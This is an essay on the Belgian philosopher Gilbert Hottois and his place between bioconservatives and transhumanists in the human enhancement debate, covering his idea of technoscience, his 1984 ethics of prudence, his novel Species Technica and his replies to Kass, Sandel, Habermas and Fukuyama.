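# Gilbert Hottois between bioconservatives and transhumanists in the human enhancement debate

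## The enhancement debate and Hottois's place in it

Gilbert Hottois (1946–2019) was a Belgian philosopher of technology and a pioneer of bioethics in Belgium. He taught at the Université libre de Bruxelles, and from the 1970s until his death he kept asking what would become of the human species once technology could rebuild it. Late in his career, this question led him into the debate over human enhancement, the use of technology on the body or brain to raise a person's capacities beyond what restoring health requires. Some participants want to forbid all or most enhancement in the name of human nature or dignity. Others expect it to free people from ageing and perhaps from death. Hottois rejected the first group's prohibitions but did not believe the prophecies common in the second.

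### Enhancement and therapy

A healthy student who takes Ritalin, a drug for attention disorders, to get through an exam is enhancing herself, and so is a cyclist who dopes. In 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui went further and edited human embryos in the hope of making them resistant to HIV. Jean-Noël Missa recounts the episode in *Gilbert Hottois y "Species Technica"* (2021).

Therapy, by contrast, is supposed to return a sick person to a normal state. He's experiment is hard to classify because the embryos had no disease. A healthy child who gets a vaccine has no disease either, yet few people regard vaccination as a suspect attempt to surpass human nature. The British philosopher John Harris compared resistance genes to vaccines in this way, and Hottois reports the comparison in *Humanisme, transhumanisme, posthumanisme* (2013), a lecture he gave in Bogotá that surveys the whole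 debate. Harris's other example was memory in old age. Some forgetting is normal at eighty, so a pill against it would take the patient past what is normal for her age, yet many people would call it a treatment.

The standard of normality also changes. A German and Dutch team that studied enhancement for the European Parliament in 2009 observed that competitive societies turn adequate behaviour into a deficiency, which people then ask medicine to correct. Drug regulation further widens the range of what counts as pathological. Because regulators approve drugs for diseases, someone who merely wants to concentrate better has to pass for a patient first.

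There is still a difference between therapy and enhancement. The same team pointed out that a successful therapy ends when the patient recovers, whereas enhancement responds to desire and has no such stopping point. The distinction is vague in borderline cases but clear enough for most of a doctor's work. It is a shaky basis for a ban, though, because anyone who would permit all therapy and forbid all enhancement has to decide how to classify vaccines.

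The European team dropped the distinction between therapy and enhancement for its own purposes. It defined enhancement as a "modification aimed at improving individual human performance" by scientific or technological intervention in the body, a definition that includes some therapies. It excluded schooling, physical exercise, coca leaves and ordinary devices outside the body, since otherwise nearly everything people do would count as enhancement.

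French writers face a further difficulty because they translate "enhancement" as both *amélioration* (improvement) and *augmentation* (increase). Hottois often joined the two with a hyphen. Jérôme Ravat separates them in *L'homme augmenté est-il immoral ?* (2016), with good reason, since increasing a capacity does not necessarily improve anyone's life.

### The two camps

The camps formed around 2000, and two American reports did much to deepen the division between them. The National Science Foundation sponsored the first, *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance* (2002), edited by Mihail Roco, an engineer and promoter of nanotechnology, and William Sims Bainbridge, a sociologist of religion. They urged the US government to combine nanotechnology, biotechnology, computing and cognitive science to improve human performance, and they devoted one of the report's six main parts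 to national security. The second, *Beyond Therapy* (2003), came from the President's Council on Bioethics, which George W. Bush had created in 2001. The report discussed choosing better children, boosting performance, prolonging life and brightening moods, and opposed all of these where they went beyond healing. Hottois read it as a reaction against the first.

Leon Kass chaired the council. He had worked in molecular biology until *Brave New World* and C. S. Lewis's *The Abolition of Man* turned him towards bioethics. Its members included the political scientist Francis Fukuyama, author of *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), and the philosopher Michael Sandel, who later wrote *The Case against Perfection* (2007). Hottois classes all three, along with the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, as bioconservatives, meaning people who oppose all or most enhancement in the name of human nature, dignity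 or the given conditions of life.

The label "bioconservative" comes from the opponents of the thinkers it describes. Nicolas Le Dévédec, in *Entre la sacralisation de la vie et l'essentialisation de la nature humaine* (2017), cites a source that dates its rise to around 2004, in American arguments over biotechnology. He uses the label knowing that it covers thinkers who differ. Habermas fits it least well. He comes from the Frankfurt School, a tradition of critical social theory, and his part in the debate began in Germany. In *La technoscience*, a lecture on technophobia and technophilia, Hottois recalls the 1999 quarrel in which Habermas denounced Peter Sloterdijk, another German philosopher, over the idea of an "anthropotechnology", a technical shaping of human beings.

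Transhumanism is the view that people should be free to use technology to improve their physical, cognitive and emotional capacities indefinitely. The biologist Julian Huxley coined the word, but the organised movement is much younger. Max More, a British philosopher living in California, and Tom Morrow launched *Extropy Magazine* in 1988 and the Extropy Institute in 1992. They invented the word "extropy" as the opposite of entropy, and their version of transhumanism was libertarian. In 1998 Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher who taught at Oxford, and David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association to give transhumanists of all political views a common organisation and to persuade universities to take the subject seriously.

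Missa describes the new association as more social in outlook than the Extropians. James Hughes, its American director, made its politics explicit in *Citizen Cyborg* (2004). He took European-style social democracies as his model and wanted the state to decide which enhancements everyone should receive and which could be left to the market. The libertarians disliked this. According to Hottois, the conflict divided the movement in 2006 and pushed the association towards the centre, and in 2008 it took the name Humanity+.

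Many transhumanists also speak of the posthuman, a being either altered or newly made that would not count as human in the present sense. A "transhuman" would be partway there, though nobody can say where one condition ends and the other begins. Transhumanists imagine two routes to the posthuman, altering people biologically and creating conscious machines. Hottois used "trans/posthumanism" for the full range of ideas about transforming or surpassing the human species.

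In 2004 Fukuyama called transhumanism the world's most dangerous idea. (Hottois's lecture misdates the remark to 2000.) By then the two sides opposed each other, but they were organized differently. Transhumanists could join an association and sign a declaration. Bioconservatives were linked only by a shared outlook and, for some years, a presidential council that Barack Obama dissolved in 2009.

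### Technoscience, symbolic means and material means

Hottois brought to this dispute a vocabulary he had developed decades earlier in opposition to the philosophers of his youth. He thought they had confined themselves to discussing language while laboratories were changing the world, and he wanted a word for what they ignored. Xavier Guchet, in *Les technosciences*, credits him with inventing "technoscience" and dates his regular use of it to the mid-1970s. Hottois's own encyclopedia entry, *Technoscience*, identifies a 1978 article as the term's first important occurrence. Missa found it earlier, in Hottois's 1976 doctoral thesis, in a sentence that also contains the word "transhuman".

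Technoscience is modern science understood as an activity that operates on and changes things, and that is inseparable from technology. Hottois thought contemporary research did not fit the older picture, in which scientists first find out how the world is and engineers then apply the findings. One of his examples was the OncoMouse, a patented line of genetically altered mice that researchers use to study how certain cancers begin. The mouse is at once a living animal, an invention and a means of understanding a disease, which makes it hard to separate the knowledge from the product.

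In the 1980s, Jean-François Lyotard and Bruno Latour spread Hottois's term "technoscience" with meanings of their own, and in France it became a label for much that people dislike about technocracy and global capitalism. Hottois regretted that this usage left out exploration and creativity, but he still thought researchers needed ethics. In a later chapter on the history of the word, he described technoscientific research as the work of a "plural subject in need of a moral conscience".

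His other tool is a contrast between symbolic and material means of changing people. Symbolic means are language, education, institutions, religion and art. Material means are technologies applied to the body. A teacher can improve a child's memory with rhymes and practice, while a drug or an implant would do it by acting directly on the child's brain. Hottois observed that philosophers, even those who liked technology, had mostly accepted only symbolic means. His best example is Gilbert Simondon, a French philosopher who in the 1950s defended machines against intellectuals who despised them. Simondon wanted techniques to rebuild the human environment, but he held that human beings themselves could be improved only through culture.

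The same preference appears in official policy. When a European Union expert group responded to the American report in 2004, its rapporteur, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann, proposed engineering *for* the mind and the body instead of engineering *of* the mind and the body. Material technology could be used to reshape houses and cities and to treat the sick, but not to alter healthy bodies and brains. Transhumanists reject this restriction. They share much with older believers in progress, including faith in reason and education, but differ from them in supporting the use of material technologies on the person. Hottois's contrast therefore distinguishes the parties to the debate better than the division between left and right does.

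The distinction is imperfect, and Hottois knew it. He faulted Simondon for overlooking that language is also artificial and invented, and has a material side. The objection can be taken further than he took it there, because schooling also changes brains. Teaching and implanting then differ in their route, their speed and perhaps their reversibility, and anyone who accepts one and condemns the other has to explain why those differences matter morally.

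### Career and books

Gilbert Hottois was born in Etterbeek, Brussels, on 29 March 1946, according to the French national library's record, *Gilbert Hottois (1946-2019)*. He discovered science fiction at ten or twelve and later said that it had formed his imagination. He studied Romance philology and then philosophy at the Université libre de Bruxelles, where in 1976 he defended a doctoral thesis on the "inflation of language" in contemporary philosophy. According to Missa's *Éloge de Gilbert Hottois* (2022), he came to bioethics partly by accident. A Belgian state secretary, Wivina Demeester, was planning a national conference for 1987 and wanted every current of opinion represented. Only the Catholic universities had done serious work on the subject, so she asked Hottois to provide a secular voice. In 1986 he and Charles Susanne founded a centre for interdisciplinary research in bioethics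 in Brussels. He sat on Belgium's national bioethics committee from 1996 to 2010 and also served on the European Group on Ethics, which advises the European Commission.

His main books from 1984 to 2017 run as follows:

- *Le signe et la technique* (1984) sets technology against language and argues that its future is opaque.
- *Pour une éthique dans un univers technicien* (1984) is a short book that asks what to do about this, and recommends prudence.
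- *Le paradigme bioéthique* (1990) presents bioethics as an ethics for technoscience.
- *Simondon et la philosophie de la "culture technique"* (1993) examines the philosopher of machines.
- *Entre symboles et technosciences* (1996) retraces his own path and asks how a philosopher can accompany technoscience.
- *Essais de philosophie bioéthique et biopolitique* (1999) joins bioethics to politics.
- *Species Technica* (2002) is a science-fiction novel he had written over about two weeks in 1981, with a new dialogue attached.
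- *Philosophies des sciences, philosophies des techniques* (2004) asks why philosophers of science and philosophers of technology ignored each other.
- *Qu'est-ce que la bioéthique ?* (2004) takes up the definition of the field.
- *Dignité et diversité des hommes* (2009) turns to human dignity.
- *Généalogies philosophique, politique et imaginaire de la technoscience* (2013) reprints the third part of his thesis.
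- *Le transhumanisme est-il un humanisme ?* (2014) puts its question in the title, and his answer is a conditional yes.
- *Encyclopédie du trans/posthumanisme* (2015), which he edited with Missa and Laurence Perbal, maps the field.
- *Philosophie et idéologies trans/posthumanistes* (2017) separates the philosophy in the movement from its ideologies.

### Between the camps

Hottois fits easily between the bioconservatives and the transhumanists. In his 2013 lecture, he faulted both American reports as one-sided, and in *Esquisse d'une caractérisation philosophique du transhumanisme* (2015) he set out to treat transhumanism as a philosophy while avoiding short-term prophecy and fascination with gadgets. When Missa asked him about the movement for the 2002 dialogue, he replied that he had not known it existed and agreed that it sounded naively optimistic.

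But in the 2013 lecture Hottois also dismisses the objections of those who oppose enhancement absolutely as theological, metaphysical, irrational or false, and he ends by identifying transhumanism, properly understood, with progressive humanism. Missa, who was his student, colleague and friend, counts him as a transhumanist philosopher. Missa may be wrong, and Hottois was wary of militants. Still, a person may stand between two camps because he wants a moderate amount of enhancement, because he finds the reasoning on both sides poor, or because he belongs to one camp but is embarrassed by how its members behave. It remains to be settled which of these was Hottois's position, and whether he was ever as far from the transhumanists as he was from Kass and Habermas.

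## From 1984 to 2002: an unforeseeable future and a cautious ethics

When Hottois published his two books of 1984, neither the bioconservative nor the transhumanist camp had formed. He was arguing instead with philosophers who wrote only about language and with popular futurologists who expected humanity to take charge of its own evolution. *Le Signe et la Technique* condenses his doctoral thesis and has a preface by Jacques Ellul, the French theorist who described technology as a system that grows almost by itself. The book leaves very little room for ethics, and Hottois tried to find some in a much smaller volume, *Pour une éthique dans un univers technicien*.

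### A species without a fixed essence

The argument depends on the contrast between symbolic and material means, which Hottois (1986) applies to the treatment of a troubled mind in *L’inflation du langage et la dissociation du sens dans la philosophie contemporaine*. A psychoanalyst works entirely through language, while electrical stimulation of the brain can directly raise or lower pain, aggression and docility.

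He thought philosophers had missed what follows from this. They usually treated technology as a set of tools for fulfilling human nature, and Marxism was his clearest example. On that view, history is like a chrysalis from which humanity emerges in its completed form. But human nature can be the standard for judging technology only if technology leaves it unchanged, and Hottois saw that this was ceasing to be true. He listed interventions on the life cycle from conception to death, on learning, on outer and inner experience, and on the species itself. *Gilbert Hottois, penseur de la technique* (Goffi, 1988) gives the examples of sperm banks, test-tube babies and sensory prostheses, which already existed, and cloning and the control of ageing, which were still possibilities.

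Hottois therefore gave up the idea of a stable human essence. He saw humanity as a *species technica*, a technical species, or, in a French phrase quoted by Missa, a "plastic node" of possibilities that nobody can anticipate. Past evolution supports this view, since an aimless process produced *Homo sapiens*. In *Le progrès*, which restates the argument, Hottois (1990) adds that nothing in science suggests the process should stop there.

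### Black transcendence

Hottois denied that a species able to change could decide what to change into. He argued that it is hard enough to guess which inventions will come out of present knowledge. Later ones will depend on layers of science and technology that do not exist yet, and nobody can work out the consequences of those. Vacca (2008), in *L’accompagnamento filosofico alle tecnoscienze*, a thesis on Hottois, points out that Hottois also described technical growth as a proliferation of combinations in every direction, and thought the goals people see in it are justifications they supply afterwards.

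Hottois attacked Alvin Toffler on this ground. Toffler, the American author of *Future Shock* (1970), urged humanity to take conscious control of its evolution. The young Hottois had learned much of his science from popular writers, Toffler among them, but by 1984 he found this appeal naive. He replied that to direct evolution consciously, people would have to know beforehand what each experiment would do to human beings, and research would then no longer involve invention. Missa reports that he mocked those who proclaimed an evolutionary epic under human command. Hottois saw humanity as the product and vehicle of technical change, which it never directs.

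Hottois used "black transcendence" as a metaphor for the resulting future, which is open without limit and which nobody can foresee. In the thesis he had called it the "cosmic wall". It is a transcendence because it goes beyond everything human, and it is black because no religion, philosophy or story sheds light on it. Goffi quotes his gloss, the "blind and mute engendering of the future". Capurro (1987), in *Technics, Ethics, and the Question of Phenomenology*, takes the phrase to refer to an experience of enigma, openness and human impotence, and warns that it is not a disguised name for God.

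Hottois liked to provoke this experience by asking what will have become of man in a million years. Goffi compares this to asking, at the end of the Pliocene more than two million years ago, what evolution would make of the upright creatures on the steppe. Hottois explains that such questions are meant to break the habit of treating time as a story with a beginning and an end, not to be answered. A story needs memory and continuity, and the idea of a tradition lasting a billion years makes no sense.

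The argument is persuasive about the next million years but much weaker about the next ten, because a government that cannot foresee the state of genetics in a century can still refuse to license a particular procedure this year. Hottois closed this gap with a stronger claim, that technology has its own imperative and whatever can be done must be done. If that is right, refusing a procedure only delays it. By 1990 Hottois had partly withdrawn the claim. He opens the article by criticising Habermas, who had flatly called the thesis of autonomous technical progress false, and he suspects Habermas of believing that a technical rebuilding of the species cannot happen because it must not. Yet near the end he concedes a good deal to Habermas by granting that a fully autonomous techno-evolution does not exist, since people remain its driving force.

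Goffi attacks the claim of blindness on different grounds. Hottois had reduced science to calculation and manipulation, leaving no independent theory. Goffi answers that a theory can explain without predicting, as Darwin's does, and that nobody could write popular science if theories were only mathematical formalism. The objection is sound, but it only partly weakens Hottois's position, because people who fully understand their science can still fail to foresee what others will build with it.

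### The last lines of the thesis

Hottois had ended his 1976 thesis with a bolder view of changing human beings than this caution might suggest. In the closing lines, which Missa gives in French, he wrote that man's ultimate dignity no longer seeks to assert itself by accepting human nature, but "in the daring and the risk" of denying it. He had in mind especially finitude, the limits that ageing, suffering and death set to life. He added that he said this without exaltation.

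Missa reads the lines as an early transhumanist choice and paraphrases Hottois as writing that dignity *must* seek to assert itself in this way. But the French uses only a participle, *cherchant* ("seeking"), which need not recommend anything. Hottois may simply have been describing where human pride was heading. Still, "dignity" and "daring" are not neutral words for a denial of human nature, and Hottois had plainly stopped equating human worth with a fixed nature.

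### What are we going to make of man?

*Le Signe et la Technique* raises a difficulty for ethics because moral concepts belong to the human form of life, so it is unclear how anyone could use them to judge beings outside it. Hottois also feared that doing everything technology permits would lead to a world without moral experience.

In *Pour une éthique dans un univers technicien*, Hottois moved from the theoretical question of what will become of man in a million years to a practical one that needs answers soon: "What are we going to make of man?" He still held that science evolves by its own dynamic, but he denied that this abolishes choice, because people keep some power to slow or encourage research.

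Hottois saw three options: try everything that technoscience makes possible, preserve natural man, or try some possibilities and not others, by criteria still to be found. According to Missa, he dismissed the first two as oversimplifications. The companion book gives reasons for rejecting both. Trying everything would eventually include experiments that destroy the moral sense itself, and then nobody would be left to judge whether they had gone well. In Vacca's account, conservative principles, followed to their conclusion, lead people to abandon technology altogether, and few conservatives want to give up medicine. That left the selective course, which Hottois called the way of prudence.

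Selection needs a criterion, and Hottois thought "the good" was too vague and misleading to be one. He proposed instead to preserve the capacity for ethics, meaning people's feeling that human beings have value because they are the source of all value. As Capurro explains, Hottois claimed no ultimate foundation for this. The choice in favour of humanity comes from life rather than logic. It means respecting and helping one another, which Hottois was willing to call love.

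Capurro objected, asking why we should preserve the human when Nietzsche had suggested that man should be overcome. Hottois cannot prove Nietzsche wrong after disclaiming any foundation, but he could reply that anyone who asks what ought to be overcome is already using the capacity Hottois wants to save.

### Can the criterion decide a case?

The criterion can decide some cases. Brain stimulation that made people permanently docile would damage their ability to judge and choose, so prudence would forbid it. But the criterion does not settle most of the cases that reach a hospital or a legislature. Editing an embryo to resist HIV would leave the future child's conscience intact, so the criterion gives no reason to object, although the risk to the child clearly does. It gives no reason to object to a memory pill either. Hottois had found an outer limit, and cases within it have to be decided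 on other grounds.

Even this limit is unclear. Goffi observes that Hottois ties ethical sensitivity to an authentically human life on earth, which is hard to define, and that Hottois cannot have meant the mere survival of the biological species. Perhaps, Goffi suggests, he was thinking of what the German philosopher Karl Jaspers called "limit situations", inescapable experiences such as suffering and death. If so, a treatment that stopped ageing might cross the limit, and Hottois's position would be close to that of the people he later opposed. If he meant only the ability to value and choose, the treatment would stay within the limit. Goffi imagines that people who had stopped ageing would find most philosophy from Plato to Heidegger impenetrable. That would be a loss, but they could still have a conscience without understanding it.

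The two books of 1984 may conflict. Applying the criterion requires predicting whether an intervention will destroy the moral sense, but in *Le Signe et la Technique* Hottois had denied that anyone can predict what human beings will become through technology. The books are compatible if people can predict the short-term effects of a single intervention, and if refusing it makes some difference. This seems to be what he meant by prudence, since in the last sentence of *Pour une éthique* he derives the need for it from the opacity of the future. Prudence still cannot guarantee that the moral sense will survive, because a long series of changes, each apparently harmless to it, might eventually destroy it.

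Hottois does not seem to have expected a guarantee. Goffi calls his attitude a resistance without illusions and distinguishes it from technophobia. Hottois had defended himself in the same way in 1985, when he told an audience in Quebec not to mistake his analysis for an attack on technology.

### Gillian's son

Hottois had already explored the problem in fiction. After the thesis he felt he had said everything he could as a philosopher, and he wrote *Species Technica* in 1981 to get past the block. Gérard Klein, who assessed the manuscript, found it too conceptual for a popular science-fiction series, and it was not published until 2002. Missa recounts the plot in some detail.

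André Gillian is a Brussels philosopher whose latest book, also called *Species Technica*, gives cautious support to research on using technology to surpass the human. His wife and son have disappeared, and he is looking for them when a biocybernetics institute at Gador, in Andalusia, invites him to lecture. The institute turns out to belong to a network run by the Technoscientists, who experiment in secret on altering people and joining them to machines. They are at war with the Anarchecs, terrorists hostile to technoscience, whom Gillian blames for the kidnapping.

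In his lecture, Gillian asks whether people have the right to take the human apart and turn it into something unknown. He also wonders whether good and evil still apply, since they are values of *Homo sapiens* and the process is supposed to go beyond the species. He is convinced that somebody, somewhere, will always try whatever is possible, and he thinks this is good. He leans away from preservation because the forces behind it already seem strong enough to him, and he suggests that man may be so well preserved that he is starting to rot.

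Then he learns about a project called Sons of Man. The Technoscientists want to build a "cybernetic mosaic", a network of computers coupled with human neural tissue, which would give them instructions for making humanity's successor. The project's director, Professor Spinrad, has taken the brain of Gillian's son to use in the mosaic. Gillian sets out to destroy the creature, but Spinrad's followers capture him and use technical means to induce dementia.

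The parties correspond roughly to the options of 1984. The Technoscientists will try anything, the Anarchecs want to stop them, and Gillian wrongly believes that he stands in between. He welcomes the prospect that everything possible will be tried, so he cannot call his support cautious. The project also resembles black transcendence in practice, because the Technoscientists do not know what they will make and are waiting for a machine to tell them.

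Gillian turns against Sons of Man because of the fate of one child. The criterion of preserving the capacity for ethics would condemn the project if the successor had no conscience, but nobody can know that in advance, and Spinrad has committed his crime before the question arises. An ordinary rule against using people as material condemns the project at once. The story therefore exposes a gap in an ethics that Hottois framed at the level of the species. Professor Jauret, a character Hottois modelled on his thesis supervisor Jean Paumen, is concerned with individuals. He looks after the suffering people who cross his path and has no ambition to rescue the essence of man. He is Gillian's friend but does not share Gillian's ideas.

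Hottois denied that the novel was autobiographical, but Missa sees much of him in Gillian and thinks the two held the same views, though Gillian was more aggressive. The ending suggests some distance between them, but not a change of mind about technology.

### The dialogue of 2002

Hottois attached to the novel a dialogue with Missa, who had emailed him some questions. Hottois himself invented many of the questions that appear under Missa's name.

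Hottois is warmer toward technoscience here than he was in 1984. He calls the growth of technoscientific knowledge and power emancipating. He says that human beings and societies will change, and that the real problem is to negotiate the changes so that they cause as little suffering as possible and give people more chances to flourish. A doctor can apply that test to an embryo or a pill, which was not possible with the 1984 criterion. His years on ethics committees may have contributed to the change in his view.

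The question about transhumanism came from Missa, and Hottois did not yet know of the movement. When Missa reread the answer in 2019, he was astonished, given the themes of the 1976 thesis, but few people in French-speaking countries had heard of transhumanism when he asked the question.

Hottois recognised several of his own questions in Missa's brief description. He singled out the relation to Enlightenment humanism and the challenge to the therapeutic paradigm, the rule that medicine may restore a normal state but not go beyond it. He found the transhumanists naive, but said his own greater caution did not come from fear. He thought the prospects that excited them were far more complex, ambivalent, distant and slow than they suggested. Still, he did not want to condemn their candour and enthusiasm wholesale, and suggested they might prove to be the true idealists of tomorrow. In 1984 he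 had mocked Toffler for a very similar hope.

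## His case against appeals to nature, dignity and finitude

In 2002, the year he called transhumanists naive, Hottois published an essay against people who reject the technical shaping of human beings on principle. It came out in Greek as *Από την ανθρωπολογία στην ανθρωποτεχνική;* ("From anthropology to anthropotechnics?", 2002) and in French as *De l'anthropologie à l'anthropotechnique ?* (2005). He takes up a question from John Harris. If parents and schools use education to make children cleverer and healthier, why not use genetic engineering for the same purposes, provided it is safe?

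Harris's answer did not satisfy Hottois, who traced the resistance to enhancement to an old belief about language. This belief, which goes back to the Greek *logos* and the biblical Word, holds that language makes people human and is the only legitimate means of improving them. Hottois found it in Habermas, Heidegger, Wittgenstein and Rorty, who otherwise agreed on little. On this view, people may act on the world as makers (*homo faber*) but on themselves only as talkers (*homo loquax*). Medicine is the one exception, and only while it restores a natural state.

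Hottois stated his main objection most precisely in his 2013 Bogotá lecture. He argued that traditional humanisms, both Judaeo-Christian and philosophical, are largely pre-Darwinian and "recognise History, but hardly Evolution". In his view, they imagine future progress only as improving the environment and improving people through symbolic means such as education and fairer institutions. He repeated the passage almost word for word in *Visages du trans/posthumanisme a la lumiere de la question de l’humanisme* (2015), a second Bogotá lecture.

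The charge includes both a claim about what humanists believe and a complaint about the means they allow. One can apply without the other, because someone may accept everything Darwin wrote and still prefer teaching to implants.

### Finitude and particular limits

Many humanists also ask people to accept finitude. Hottois agreed that human beings will probably always have some limits, but he denied that this is a reason to keep any particular one. Catching a certain disease, giving birth in pain and having to memorise by tedious repetition are limits that people may one day remove. He said the same of death. The philosopher Anne Fagot had shown that medical analysis can always find at least one cause for any death, and Hottois inferred that researchers can investigate each cause and perhaps act on it.

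He also thought that people came to revere their limits because, for thousands of years, they could do very little about suffering and death and so told stories that made both bearable. That is plausible, but a belief that began as a consolation can still be true, so his history of the belief does not refute someone who thinks that a life with an end goes better than one without.

### The official reports

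Hottois thought the same assumptions guided public policy. In his 2013 lecture, he accused the President's Council on Bioethics of celebrating finitude in *Beyond Therapy*. In his account, the council wanted parents to respect genetic chance and their children to bear effort, pain, ageing and death through strength of soul. He saw a religious inspiration throughout. His summary is somewhat unfair to the council, which found the distinction between healing and enhancement inadequate for moral analysis.

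He thought the American convergence report of 2002 was just as one-sided in the opposite direction. Its editors, Roco and Bainbridge, reasoned that at the scale of atoms everything consists of the same matter, and the differences between living and inert, or natural and artificial, are no longer absolute. An engineer can then regard a human being as a natural construction that might have turned out better. The editors' enthusiasm annoyed Hottois, though he did not object to their materialism. He criticized them for mentioning risks only briefly and for assuming that technology would also solve most of the psychological, social and ethical problems it raised.

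The European reply of 2004 is Hottois's clearest example of a humanism that allows only symbolic means. Nordmann wanted engineering "for" the mind and body but not "of" them, and he proposed giving the humanities at least as much weight as the new technologies. "Accompanying research" would set goals for those technologies in advance, according to European values. Hottois saw a resemblance to his own idea of a philosopher who accompanies technoscience, but he suspected the European Union of using ethics partly to give itself a political identity.

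Another European report of 2004 suggests a better objection to Nordmann's formula. Its editor, the German computer scientist Wolfgang Bibel, imagined cities with an invisible intelligent network that would constantly interact with their inhabitants. Hottois pointed out that people might come to depend on it completely and lose their capacity for autonomy. Engineers can therefore change people profoundly without touching their bodies, so a rule that confines technology to the environment does not protect human beings as they are.

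Hottois liked the European Parliament's 2009 study best. Its German and Dutch team rejected both a total ban and laissez-faire, and recommended judging enhancements case by case under a "reasoned restrictive approach". Therapy would have priority, but some other requests could be granted. The team also noticed that the EU was already funding research with possible uses beyond medicine, including work on artificial hands and links between brains and robots.

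The team advised against encouraging long-term speculation, and Hottois wondered whether this advice protected Europe's largely Christian and socialist account of progress from criticism. The team may simply have thought that advising a parliament on drugs like Ritalin was more urgent than advising it on the posthuman.

### Kass and Sandel on dignity and gifts

Hottois's charge fits Kass well. As Le Dévédec explains, Kass starts from Kant's rule that nobody may treat a person merely as a means, and adds that the body is part of the person, not just something she owns. He grants that dignity evolves, but holds that some human characteristics are essential and that without them we would become something else. He also thinks a new ethics needs a religious conception of humanity, because nature is an insufficient guide.

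Le Dévédec rejects this religious conclusion but keeps the point about the body, because people who regard the body as raw material will more readily buy and sell it. Hottois's appeal to evolution does not answer this concern, because a trade in kidneys would be no more acceptable if the species had no fixed essence.

Sandel objects to the desire for mastery itself. He asks people to appreciate life as a gift. He admits that this attitude is partly religious but believes it also makes sense outside religion. In the 2013 lecture, Hottois cites two of Sandel's critics with evident sympathy. The bioethicist Arthur Caplan replies that a gift requires a giver and that there is none in nature. To explain Caplan's argument, Hottois asks whether we should be grateful for the disappearance of the dinosaurs. The philosopher Frances Kamm argues that people can seek mastery for good purposes and that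 submission is not always a virtue.

Caplan's reply defeats the gift metaphor, but Sandel could argue without it, since parents who love a child they did not choose have an admirable attitude whether or not anyone gave them the child. Kamm's reply is more damaging, because the same parents may want to master their child's illness.

### Habermas and the designed child

Habermas's argument in *The Future of Human Nature* (2001) is much harder for Hottois to dismiss. If parents alter an embryo to give their daughter a talent for music, she will discover when she grows up that someone else planned part of her bodily constitution. Habermas fears that she may be unable to see herself as the sole author of her life, or as the equal of those who designed her.

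Parents impose plans on their children through upbringing too. Habermas replies that an adolescent can argue with her parents, reinterpret what they taught her and reject it, but cannot respond in this way to genes they chose for her. He would permit genetic treatment of a grave disease, since parents may presume that the future person would agree to it. He does not think they can presume such agreement about talents, because even a good memory can be a burden to someone who is unable to forget.

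The first half of Hottois's charge does not apply to this argument. Habermas cares about the difference between what grows and what someone makes, but his position does not require a fixed human essence, and he can fully accept evolution. He is concerned with relations between people who should regard one another as free and equal. The second half does apply to him, because he accepts upbringing and rejects genetic design. But he prefers symbolic means because a child can answer back.

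Hottois gives a better reply in his writing on cloning. In April 1997 France's national ethics committee told the president that the "great lottery of heredity" protects human beings, and that cloning would abolish it. Hottois answered that genes do not fix a personality, and that a parent who had grown up with the same genome might help the clone avoid some of the mistakes the parent had made. He added that religious or ideological indoctrination threatens a child's autonomy more than cloning would. He thought it absurd to base freedom on random mutations when it depends on reflection and on living in an open society.

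This is a strong answer to the French committee, but Habermas can accept most of it. He worries about what the child will think once she knows that somebody chose for her, and that worry does not depend on genetic determinism. Hottois conceded that a clone's view of herself, and society's view of her, would matter greatly. He expected her relationship with the parent to be difficult, as human relationships are, but not hopeless. Too few designed children have grown up to settle the disagreement.

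The point about indoctrination weakens Habermas's contrast, since some upbringings are nearly as hard to undo as a genetic change. His argument still gives parents a good reason not to choose particular talents for their children. But it gives no reason to stop an adult from choosing to take a memory pill, so it cannot support a general case against enhancement.

Hottois also made this charge against Sloterdijk, Habermas's opponent in their 1999 quarrel. He agreed with Sloterdijk that literary education was losing its power to form people and societies. But he thought Sloterdijk was fatalistic about technology and still attached to language, since Sloterdijk allowed human beings to be creative only in metaphors. In *Philosophie et idéologies trans/posthumanistes* (2017), Hottois gives about three pages to Sloterdijk, Fukuyama and Habermas together, and more than fifteen to Bostrom's ideas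 about superintelligent machines.

### Fukuyama and equal rights

Fukuyama's argument in *Our Posthuman Future* rests on human nature, by which he means the characteristics typical of the species that come from genes rather than from the environment. He thinks people's dignity comes from the whole combination of these characteristics, rather than from reason, moral choice or any other single one. He calls this combination "Factor X" and argues that people have equal rights because they share it. If biotechnology gave some people a very different nature, the belief in equality would lose its basis. He therefore wants governments to regulate biotechnology and to distinguish therapy from enhancement.

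In his 2004 attack on transhumanism, Fukuyama described human beings as complex products of a long evolutionary process, whose good characteristics depend on their bad ones, so it would be unfair to accuse him of ignoring evolution. In a passage that Le Dévédec quotes, he also asked for the same humility towards human nature that environmentalists had taught towards the rest of nature.

Hottois granted that cloning is contrary to human nature as it stands, and said this should make people extremely prudent. But he denied that a description of how human beings now live can justify an absolute prohibition. Fukuyama knew this type of objection and argued that rights have to come from some account of what human beings are like. Even so, he has to show why a particular change would be harmful, because most changes to a typical human characteristic would not affect equality.

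Hottois also agreed with transhumanists that moral standing should depend on capacities such as sentience and consciousness rather than on species. Posthumans would then have rights too, which deals with the danger of excluding them. But Fukuyama also worried that they would claim more rights than everyone else, and if rights follow capacities, greater capacities might seem to justify greater rights. In the 2013 lecture Hottois mentions a table by Hughes that puts great apes on the same level as young children and adults with dementia, and Fukuyama could reasonably find such a ranking alarming.

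A sensible answer to Fukuyama is to set a threshold above which everyone has equal rights, just as clever citizens today get no extra votes. But people would have to defend the threshold politically, because evolutionary theory does not supply one.

### Teilhard de Chardin and Julian Huxley

Not all religious thinkers have resisted the idea of surpassing humanity. Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit and palaeontologist, used the word "transhuman" in a 1950 text. He accepted evolution and welcomed technology. He admired radio and television networks for uniting humanity, and imagined that brains might one day communicate directly.

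Hottois objected to Teilhard's account of how evolution would end. Teilhard believed that evolution has a direction and a goal that belong to a divine order. He expected humanity to become a single planetary consciousness and finally leave matter behind to reach the "Omega point", a union with God. He thought technology could take people only part of the way, and God would have to complete the work. Hottois thought Teilhard had abandoned science and reason at this point.

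Julian Huxley gave a similar account without God. He regarded mind and matter as aspects of one natural world, and thought natural selection had produced progress without having a goal. In his view, the future is undecided and depends partly on human beings. Huxley wanted his "evolutionary humanism" to serve as a religion, but he treated its beliefs as hypotheses that new knowledge could overturn. Hottois therefore considered him the main ancestor of present-day transhumanism.

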